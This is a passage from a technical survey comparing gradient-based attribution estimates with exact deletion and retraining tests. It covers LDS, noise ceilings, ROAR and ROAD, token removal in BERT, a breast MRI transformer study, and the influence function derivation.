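| Correlation | Pearson | Spearman | Pearson |
| Cost of one removal | One forward pass | One or more training runs | One forward pass |

The fields did not reach this agreement entirely independently, since Ilyas and Mądry worked on datamodels, LDS and COAR. However, a different group introduced the sensitivity-n test several years earlier.

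If effects add up exactly, the subset test's Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size equals the Pearson correlation between the individual scores and effects. For A to E, both are 0.19, whether the researcher removes two, three or four components at a time. If the two correlations differ by more than sampling error, the cause must be interactions or noise.

Shah and colleagues found a large difference of this kind. They removed 1,136 of the 22,720 filters in an image classifier (5 percent) at a time. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results. Predictions from leave-one-out, which measures the exact effect of removing each filter alone, had a correlation of 0.34, the highest of the four alternatives they tried. Another alternative was a gradient estimate similar to attribution patching, applied to parameters instead of activations. A gradient method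 could match every individual effect exactly and still get only 0.34 on this test, so a low subset correlation does not by itself show that the gradient estimates of those effects are wrong.

### What LDS cannot detect

LDS uses ranks, so multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves it unchanged. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which predictions for group deletions had high rank correlations but possibly large absolute errors. A high LDS therefore does not mean a method can predict how much a model's loss will rise.

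LDS does not detect wrong signs either. All the subsets are the same size, so adding the same number to every training example's score raises every subset's sum equally and does not change how the subsets rank. This could make every harmful example look helpful without lowering the LDS.

The score is also insensitive to single examples. Suppose that one of 50,000 training examples has an effect of 20 on some output, and that the others have effects of +1 or −1 in equal numbers. If effects add up, a method that scores all the others correctly but gives the most influential example a zero would still have a subset correlation of about 0.996. That high score is reasonable if the goal is to predict what happens when half the data is removed, since the small effects together outweigh the large one, but missing the most influential example is a serious failure for someone trying to find the example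 responsible for an output.

Park and colleagues' gradient-based method, TRAK, reached an LDS comparable to that of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. But on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two methods' individual scores was only 0.26, even over the training examples to which the datamodel gave a non-zero score. Some disagreement is inevitable because both sets of scores contain noise, but two methods can still predict the results of removing large groups of examples about equally well without agreeing closely on which examples matter.

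### The noise ceiling

When exact measurements vary from one repetition to the next, even a perfect estimate would not correlate perfectly with them. Suppose each measurement is a stable effect t plus a random error e, and that the errors are independent of t and of each other. Two rounds of measurements then have an expected correlation of

r = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e)).

The best possible estimate is t itself. Its correlation with one round of measurements is √r, where r is this fraction, and this is the noise ceiling. An imperfect estimate's expected correlation with those measurements is √r times its correlation with t.

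Suppose someone trains two models on each of 100 subsets, and the two sets of outputs correlate at 0.25. The highest correlation an estimate can be expected to reach with one set is then 0.5. If an estimate reaches 0.45, that figure understates its correlation with the stable effect, which is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

If the results of two single training runs have a correlation of r, two averages of k runs each have a correlation of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.25, averaging five runs raises the correlation to 0.625 and the ceiling to 0.79, while averaging 50 raises the ceiling to 0.97. Park and colleagues used five runs per subset. Hong and colleagues used 50, which meant training 5,000 models for each setting. This was feasible because the models were small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. Ilyas and colleagues also compared their datamodels with averaged outputs and found a correlation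 above 0.99, which would have been lower with the output of a single run.

An LDS is hard to interpret without knowing the highest achievable score. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of around 0.5 in many settings for influence functions with a more accurate Hessian calculation. A score of 0.5 could be close to the maximum or far below it. Averaging the influence scores over several trained models often raised the LDS to 0.6, so 0.5 was not the maximum in those cases.

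The ceiling is an expected value, so an estimate can exceed it by luck when there are few subsets. An estimate can also exceed the ceiling if it shares the reference's random errors, for example because both come from the same training run. The formula is exact for Pearson correlation but approximate for Spearman. The ceiling matters less for a fixed network, where repeating a deletion or a patch gives nearly the same number and noise comes mainly from the choice of prompts or from random replacement values.

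### How reliable are deletion scores?

Tomsett and colleagues examined a different kind of unreliability in 2019, when deletion tests were already a common way to compare saliency maps (pictures showing which pixels matter). They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods with a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. For the deletion test, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image with the dataset average or with random colours, starting with either the most or the least relevant pixels. They also measured faithfulness, the Pearson correlation between attribution scores and the effects of changing single pixels.

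The results depended heavily on the order in which pixels were replaced and on the replacement colour. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored best with the average colour, and SHAP, a method derived from game theory, scored best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the rankings reversed, with the edge detector among the best and gradient times input last. Average faithfulness was close to zero for every method.

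Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on different images. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value was 0.48, below the usual threshold of about 0.65, and leaving out the edge detector reduced it to 0.37. An average score is therefore a poor guide to which method will be best on the next image. But the low values don't necessarily mean the measurements are noisy, because different methods may really be better on different images.

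Arithmetic partly explains the reversal. If effects are additive and the researcher deletes every item, the areas for the two deletion orders always sum to the total effect. For A to E, the areas are 4.13 and 5.17, which sum to 9.3. A method that does better in one order must therefore do better in the other. But Tomsett and colleagues deleted only about a tenth of the pixels, so their two tests covered opposite ends of each ranking. Interactions between pixels could separate the results further.

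Saturation probably contributed as well, because the measured output was a probability that exceeded 0.99 for 59 percent of the test images. Removing pixels that count against the predicted class can hardly raise a probability that is already near 1. Gradient times input and SHAP, which give such pixels negative scores, did worse than random when the least relevant pixels were removed first. On the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or lower, they did better than random.

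These results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration of what can go wrong. Later evidence supports part of their concern. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested deletion scores and pixel-insertion scores in a controlled setting where the correct attributions were known. The scores agreed only partly with those attributions when the altered images were unlike the training data, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues had raised earlier.

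### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting items for exact tests | Recall of the top k, for a shortlist of affordable length | The largest exact effect that the shortlist misses |
| Ranking items | Spearman correlation among items with non-negligible exact effects | The threshold, and recall of the top k |
| Predicting the size of effects | Mean absolute error, and relative error on the largest effects | The regression slope, which shows whether rescaling would help |
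| Deciding whether items help or harm | Sign agreement among items with non-negligible exact effects | The exact effects of the items with the wrong sign |
| Predicting the result of joint removal | Subset correlation, with groups as large as the planned removal | The noise ceiling, and the error in the output's own units |

For components A to E, the first row shows that a shortlist would include A only if it contained all five. The second row would need a warning that one large effect is out of place.

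Recall is the hardest of these to measure, because testing only the shortlist can't reveal what it left out. Items with low estimates have to be tested too, and a small random sample of them may not be enough. If 300 randomly chosen low-scoring components all have negligible effects, the usual 95 percent confidence limit still allows about 1 percent of the rest, or 100 out of 10,000, to have large effects.

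## Comparing input gradients with deletion

Gradient estimates should be easiest to check on input features, since deleting a feature takes a single forward pass. But published comparisons of gradients with deletion disagree widely. Some tested scores that don't estimate the effect of deletion. In others, how features were deleted affected the result as much as which attribution method was used.

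### Three scores from one gradient

Three common scores for feature i start from the same slope, ∂f/∂xᵢ:

- the plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ
- gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ
- gradient times the distance from a baseline bᵢ, (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The score with the baseline is the first-order estimate of how far the output falls when bᵢ replaces xᵢ. (A fall again counts as positive.) Gradient times input is the same estimate with a baseline of zero. The plain gradient is the slope, which measures local sensitivity and doesn't estimate the effect of any deletion.

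Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments. Putting x₁ dollars into the first and x₂ dollars into the second yields a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ dollars after ten years, so someone who invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second will have $115,000. To show the effect of the baseline, the last row of the table compares this person with an investor who puts $95,000 into the first and nothing into the second.

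| Score | x₁ | x₂ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.05 | 10 | Gain from one more dollar |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 | Loss from investing nothing |
| Gradient times distance from baseline | 5,250 | 10,000 | Loss from investing the baseline amount |

The function is linear, so every number here is exact, but x₂ ranks first by plain gradient, x₁ ranks first by gradient times input, and changing the baseline puts x₂ first again. Citing earlier work, Zhang, Han and colleagues describe eight feature attribution methods, including occlusion, the plain gradient and gradient times input, as fitting a simple model to the network, each over a different neighbourhood of the input. This helps explain why the methods can disagree about the same prediction.

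The original saliency maps showed the absolute value of the plain gradient at each pixel. They left out the sign of the effect and the size of the change. Ancona and colleagues excluded them from their comparison because a map without signs can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

It is also easy to use the wrong baseline by accident. Ancona and colleagues rescaled their images of handwritten digits to −1 for the background and 1 for the strokes. Zero is then a mid-grey, so gradient times input estimates the effect of turning a pixel grey, not of erasing a stroke. In a language model, each token is a vector, so the estimate is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the token's vector and the baseline's. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) instead added up the gradient's coordinates for each token in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and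 Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. That sum estimates the effect of adding the same tiny number to every coordinate of the token's vector. It did much worse than the other methods when they tested it by removing tokens.

The distinction probably also explains a result in *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), which ranked six attribution methods on three CIFAR-10 networks using two tests. The deletion test replaced up to 45 percent of the pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The small-step test repeatedly added a small multiple of the attribution map to the image and measured how fast accuracy fell.

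| Network | Plain gradient's rank by deletion | Its rank by small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5th of 6 | 2nd of 6 |
| Training on noisy images | 6th of 6 | 1st of 6 |
| Bayesian network | 2nd of 6 | 1st of 6 |

The gradient is by definition the direction in which a short step changes a function fastest, so the plain gradient should do well on tests that use small steps, regardless of how it does on deletion. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that deletion may be an unreliable test, and they recommend the plain gradient as the main attribution method. That advice is sensible for studying small changes, such as the barely visible ones that can fool a classifier, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what happens when a feature is missing.

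### Occlusion: deleting one feature at a time

Occlusion works for patches and words as well as for single pixels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes the exact effect as

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The patch therefore becomes zero.

Ancona and colleagues point out that, for a single feature and a baseline of zero, Rᵢ equals xᵢ times the average slope as the feature goes from 0 to xᵢ with everything else fixed. Gradient times input uses only the slope at xᵢ, so the two agree when that slope equals the average. In the earlier logistic example, the slope at x = 4 was 0.018 but the average between 0 and 4 was 0.12, so the estimate was too small by a factor of about 7.

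They used the sensitivity-n test described earlier to compare occlusion with gradient methods on twelve networks. Eight classified handwritten digits, using two designs with four activation functions each. The others were a small CIFAR-10 network with 80.5 percent accuracy, the much deeper Inception V3, tested on 1,000 photographs, and two classifiers of film reviews, both with 87.3 percent accuracy.

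The results varied with how nearly linear the network was. On one film-review classifier, which had a single hidden layer, all the methods gave equivalent results and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size, so each word evidently contributed to the output almost independently of the others. On some of the digit networks, gradient times input was closer to occlusion than the other gradient methods were. On Inception V3, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect. This pattern would be expected if slopes change more along the path in a deeper network, but the networks differed in too many ways to attribute it to depth alone.

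The near-zero correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found for single pixels are more likely to come from saturated probabilities than from mismatched baselines. They standardised their images, so the average colour was zero, which is the baseline that gradient times input assumes.

The size of the patch matters too. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the resulting map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. A network can often make up for one missing pixel from its neighbours but not for a whole missing region. First-order estimates can't reproduce this, because the estimate for a patch is just the sum of the estimates for its pixels. Patch sizes are also hard to compare between datasets. As Tomsett and colleagues note, one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image covers 0.1 percent of its area, while a 9 × 9 square in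 a typical ImageNet photograph covers 0.16 percent. (ImageNet is a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs.)

### Deletion and insertion curves

Occlusion restores each feature before deleting the next. In the region perturbation test of Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, the deletions accumulate. An attribution map puts the regions in order, r₁ to r_L, and

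x⁽⁰⁾ = x, x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ),

where g replaces the contents of one region. Samek and colleagues delete the regions once in this order and once in reverse, and propose the area between the two curves as a measure. It depends on the attribution map, the network and the replacement method together, so a small area could be the fault of any of them.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularized two curves. The deletion curve plots the probability of the class while pixels are removed. The insertion curve plots that probability while pixels are restored to an image with no detail, starting with the most important, so a large area under this curve is good.

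The insertion and deletion curves use different replacements. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can label an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon. They found that blurring gave every method higher scores. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can recover a small blurred region from its surroundings. They say the aim in deletion is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. This aim produces a steep curve, but it favours replacements that disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

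The starting point matters more for gradients, because a gradient at x describes the network near the original image. The deletion curve starts at that image, while the insertion curve starts from the baseline, where the gradient may be quite different. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) both prefer deletion for roughly this reason.

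*Look at the Variance!* also gives insertion scores for 2,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Gradient times input and occlusion both scored below a random baseline on three of the four. On one network, gradient times input scored 0.194 and occlusion 0.154, against 0.233 for the baseline. Occlusion measures effects directly, without using gradients, so a poor insertion score can't be evidence that a gradient estimate is inaccurate.

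Maps of different shapes also score well on insertion and deletion. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, a finer grid produced sharper maps and better deletion scores, while a coarser grid produced more spread-out maps and better insertion scores. In tests by Nielsen and colleagues, Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at an internal layer of the network, ranked first of six methods by insertion on all three networks but fifth or sixth by deletion.

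### ROAR: retraining after removal

A classifier that has never seen grey holes in photographs may fail on them whatever the holes cover. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect using an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 76.68 percent. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each test image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then altered the training images in the same way and trained a new network from scratch, which reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, so most of the original fall occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

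Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues applied this test to 18 attribution methods and three image collections, removing between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the highest-scoring pixels. The two tests required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) all did worse than removing pixels at random, for every collection and every fraction removed. Squaring the scores made them slightly better than random,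 and averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image made them much better.

This result is weaker evidence against gradients than it may seem, because none of the three methods estimated the change that ROAR makes. The plain gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in a pixel. Integrated gradients used a black baseline, while ROAR fills pixels with the average colour. Guided backpropagation doesn't compute the true gradient. Squaring presumably helped because ranking by signed score puts the pixels that count most strongly against a class last.

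A more basic objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the attributions. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, deleting that feature affects the original network, but a network retrained without it can learn to use the other. Hooker and colleagues argue that when accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network, and that removing several fractions of the features can expose redundancy.

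Their own artificial example illustrates how far the two networks can differ. They generated 16 features from

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

where the sign of z is the label, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is independent noise. Only four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain any signal. A ranking that puts the other twelve first ought to be the worst possible. Without retraining, however, deleting features in that order quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy. With ROAR, accuracy held up until the informative features began to go.

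The shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal, and a least-squares model can use the twelve signal-free features to estimate that noise and subtract it. Deleting them therefore damages the trained model, though a retrained model can cancel the noise with the remaining features. Hooker and colleagues count this damage as a failure of deletion without retraining. But deletion correctly shows what the original model uses, while ROAR correctly identifies which features are needed to predict the label.

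### ROAD: filling in from the neighbours

Retraining can introduce an error. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a grey patch. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

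To find out how much this matters in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the shapes of the removed regions in CIFAR-10, without any pixel values. For one attribution method it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network that sees the full images. In terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, they write

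I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third could cancel it, but it is close to zero when the holes are easy to see.

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together. Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

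| Versions compared | Average colour | Fill from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD skips retraining because it hardly changed the ranking any more. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD also tests the original network again, which removes the main objection to ROAR.

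A gradient estimate has to use the same baseline as the deletion it is compared with. With ROAD, the baseline bᵢ is computed from the neighbouring pixels, so it differs from pixel to pixel. In a patch of clear sky, the neighbours predict a pixel almost exactly, so deleting that pixel alone changes almost nothing. Gradient times input could still give it a high score, because it estimates the effect of setting the pixel to zero.

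Agreement between versions of a test doesn't prove that any of them is right, since they may share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias shared by ROAR and ROAD. They removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71 percent with the scattered pixels and 28 percent with the rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the network.

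In a 2026 version of the paper, Song and colleagues also blurred existing attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Because blurring uses only the map, it can't add information about the network, by the data processing inequality. A better ROAR or ROAD score therefore doesn't by itself show that a map contains more information about the network.

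Blurring could still have made some maps more accurate, because averaging the scores of neighbouring pixels reduces noise. Many of the 81 differences were also small, and the comparisons weren't independent. But accuracy can't explain the result with the random rectangles. Much of a map's score on these tests comes from removing solid regions, and gradient maps of pixels tend to be speckled.

### Removing words from a text

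Hase and colleagues think that when a given trained model's output falls on an altered input, the cause is clear even if the input is unfamiliar, because replacing certain features changed the output. They therefore consider the usual complaint, that unfamiliar inputs leave the cause in doubt, too weak. For the altered input to have been familiar, the model would have needed different training data, and would then have been a different model.

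Hase and colleagues also argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in training, the output depends heavily on things the data did not determine, such as the random starting parameters. Their example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Deleting the word leaves only a mask token, which the model never saw in training. Every score then depends on the model's output for that token, which is largely determined by arbitrary details of the training setup. As with unnatural images, this is a problem for interpreting Δ, not for predicting it.

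Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words from the input of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Replacing words with the mask token, or preventing the model from attending to them, preserved accuracy best. Replacing a word's vector with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than using the mask token. Gradient times input, the simplest gradient score, assumes a baseline of zero, so for these models it estimates the effect of one of the more disruptive deletions. Using the mask token's vector as the baseline bᵢ avoids this. If the test switches off attention to a token, the gradient estimate must use the slope with respect to that switch rather than the token's vector.

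They prefer to solve this by training the model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones, much as the makers of Steerling-8B did. They added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

They then compared explanation methods by comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence falls when the chosen words are removed. They averaged this fall over removals of 5 to 50 percent of the text. The table gives BERT's results in percentage points for SNLI, where the model compares two sentences, and BoolQ, where it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. LIME fits a linear model to the results of many random removals. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the best, and local search improves sets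 of words step by step.

| Method | SNLI, standard training | SNLI, with incomplete texts | BoolQ, standard training | BoolQ, with incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 34.0 | 43.2 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | 87.4 | 84.6 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Local search | 88.0 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

In the main comparison, integrated gradients ranked last or second to last of eight methods on all five datasets with the standard models, even though it used a reasonable baseline, the mask token. Part of the gap comes from the design of the comparison. The search methods run the deletion test itself up to about a thousand times and keep the best result, whereas integrated gradients tries to predict the result without running the test. When it is feasible to run a thousand exact tests on a short text, there is little need for a gradient.

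Training on incomplete texts also made a large difference, reducing random search's score on BoolQ from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues suggest that it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme when the altered texts are unfamiliar. These were small classifiers from 2021, and current language models may respond differently to missing words, so the method of removal has to be checked for each model.

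### A breast MRI case study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026) examined the same choices on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it on 792 three-dimensional breast scans to classify each as no lesion, benign or malignant, then tested seven attribution methods on another 116 scans.

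The experiment deleted patches in order of importance, 5 percent at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence. A lower area is better because it means that confidence fell sooner. The experiment used four replacements for the deleted patches. Two were black and white, set ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, which is outside the range of any scan in the test set. The third was the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth was attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore the patch.

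| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All four methods in the table combine gradients with values from inside the network. With black patches, they did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With attention masking, all four were clearly better than random. Someone who used only black patches could have concluded that the maps were worthless.

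The black scores are close to one third, which is exactly what a network would average across the three classes if it gave the same probabilities for every scan. A few black patches therefore probably overwhelmed the network wherever they were. Black patches are also a bad case for a gradient estimate because they change the input so much.

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement, but the evidence is thin for the two best methods. Gradient attention rollout was ahead with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones, though the two methods' 95 percent confidence intervals overlap for every replacement. The choice of curve made a similarly small difference. With attention masking, gradient attention rollout was ahead over the first 30 percent of deletions (0.110 against 0.117) and Grad-CAM by insertion (0.637 against 0.621).

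The gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is more robust, since Grad-CAM scored better with every replacement. HiResCAM multiplies each internal activation by its own gradient, so it is gradient times input at an inner layer, whereas Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over the image. In theory, HiResCAM is therefore closer to a first-order estimate. Poolpol and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's map of a malignant case as more diffuse, so the preference for blurred maps that Song and colleagues found may partly explain Grad-CAM's better score.

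The maps also have to be computed for the class whose confidence is being measured, because a patch that matters for another class may have little effect on that one. Poolpol and colleagues made versions that averaged the scores over all three classes, for a fair comparison with attention-only methods, which don't depend on the class. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random score of 0.512.

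The study recommends attention masking, partly because it separates the methods more clearly. A biased test could do that too, so clear separation doesn't prove accuracy. The better reason is that masking removes a patch without putting anything in its place. The study covers one network, which classified only 57 percent of the test scans correctly, so the methods may rank differently on more accurate networks.

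### Which claims a deletion test can settle

A deletion test shows how one network responds to one particular replacement. If masking a patch lowers the predicted probability of a malignant tumour from 0.8 to 0.3, that measurement holds even if the masked image is unlike anything the network was trained on. The test is also a fair reference for a gradient estimate if both use the same output, baseline and group of pixels. For example, a gradient estimate for the score before the softmax may poorly predict the change in probability.

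| Claim | Does deletion settle it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking this patch lowers the network's output by 0.5 | Yes | None |
| The gradient predicts the effect of this replacement | Yes | None, if the output and baseline match |
| The network relies on this patch in ordinary images | Only in part | Similar results from several realistic replacements |
| The network learned this from its data | No | Similar results from networks with other random seeds, or training on incomplete inputs |
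| The patch contains information needed to predict the class | No | Retraining without it, with a check that the mask doesn't reveal the class |
| The patch shows a tumour | No | A radiologist's judgement |

People usually want to make a claim about how the network handles ordinary images, and testing a single replacement for the deleted pixels is not enough to support it. If the output falls when a black square covers a tumour, the cause may be the missing tumour or the square's sharp edges. If the output also falls when the patch is filled with plausible healthy tissue, and when the network is made to ignore the patch, the edges are a much less likely explanation.

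## Comparing influence functions with retraining

Deleting a training example produces a different network, unlike deleting part of an input. An influence function uses only the trained model and its data to estimate how the parameters would have differed without that example. For simple models, the estimate agrees closely with leave-one-out retraining. For deep networks, researchers have reported correlations from well below zero to almost 1, depending largely on what they compared the estimate with.

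### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and N for the number of training examples. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

The influence function follows in four steps:

1. Down-weight one example z by ε, so that training minimises J(θ) − εL(z, θ). Call the new minimum θ(ε), with θ(0) = θ*.
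2. Differentiate this optimum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H·dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J at θ*. Therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
3. Set ε = 1/N, which removes z from the sum. The estimated change in the parameters is (1/N)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
4. Apply the chain rule to the loss on a test example. Its estimated change is (1/N)∇L(z_test, θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

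A positive result means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z helped. Moving ε from 0 to 1/N is the same intervention as lowering z's weight from 1 to 0.

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 3, and the Hessian H is 1. Removing the 6 changes the mean to 2. The loss on the 6 has a gradient of 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence function estimates a change in θ of −3/4 instead of −1. For a test example of 4, the estimated rise in loss is (−1) × (−0.75) = 0.75, but the actual rise is 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The estimate is too small because it treats θ as linear in the weight of the removed example and the test loss as linear in θ. The errors shrink when each example is a small part of the data. With 100 copies of each training example, removing a single 6 raises the test loss by 0.00755, and the estimate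 is 0.0075.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other training examples limit the change in parameters when one example is removed. The parameters move little in directions where the training loss curves steeply, but can move a long way where it is nearly flat. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into deep learning and tested what happens without the inverse Hessian. In a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, the score without the inverse Hessian for a test image of a 7 was positive for every training image of a 7, although many of those images made the model worse on the test image.

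### Damping and approximate inverses

The derivation assumes that J is twice differentiable and strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. J then has only one minimum, and H has an inverse. The derivation also assumes that training has reached this minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters can meet these conditions, but neural networks usually don't.

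A network's loss can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ divides by the curvature in each direction, which is impossible if the curvature is zero and produces huge numbers if it is close to zero. Damping adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹. If λ is 0.001, a direction with a curvature of 1 is hardly affected, but for a curvature of 0.0001 the multiplier drops from 10,000 to about 909. A curvature of −0.01 would still be negative after damping this small. Many researchers therefore also replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which leaves out the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and has no negative curvature for the usual losses.

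Size is another obstacle. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by solving for the vector

s = (H + λI)⁻¹∇L(z_test)

with repeated Hessian-vector products. They do this once per test example, and the score of each training example is then the dot product of s with that example's gradient, divided by N. One way to find H⁻¹v is to start from v₀ = v and repeat

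vⱼ = v + (I − H)vⱼ₋₁.

In one dimension, with H = 0.5 and v = 1, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. It works if the curvature in every direction is between 0 and 1. Damping can make the curvature positive, and rescaling the loss can then bring it below 1. A version called LiSSA uses a few random training examples at each step instead of the whole dataset.

### Early checks against retraining

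Koh and Liang began with logistic regression, where the assumptions hold. They trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and chose a test image that the model misclassified. They removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence one at a time, retraining after each removal with the other 499 still in place. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. The match remained good when they used LiSSA with 5,000 steps and averaged ten repeats. A single repeat was enough to identify the most influential images.

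"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tests a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and its curvature was not positive in every direction, so the paper used damping of 0.01. For the 100 images with the largest estimates, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

Koh and Liang made two choices that favoured influence functions. They continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again, and they removed only images with large estimated influence. Large effects are easier to distinguish from noise, and the comparison left out any influential image whose estimate was near zero.

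Koh and Liang also tested a support vector machine, whose hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), has a kink like that of a ReLU. The second derivative again contains no information about how close the kink is, so the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they kept the trained model but used a slightly rounded hinge in the influence calculation, the correlation with retraining was 0.95. A similar change might help with ReLU networks, but this experiment used a linear model with a single kink in its loss.

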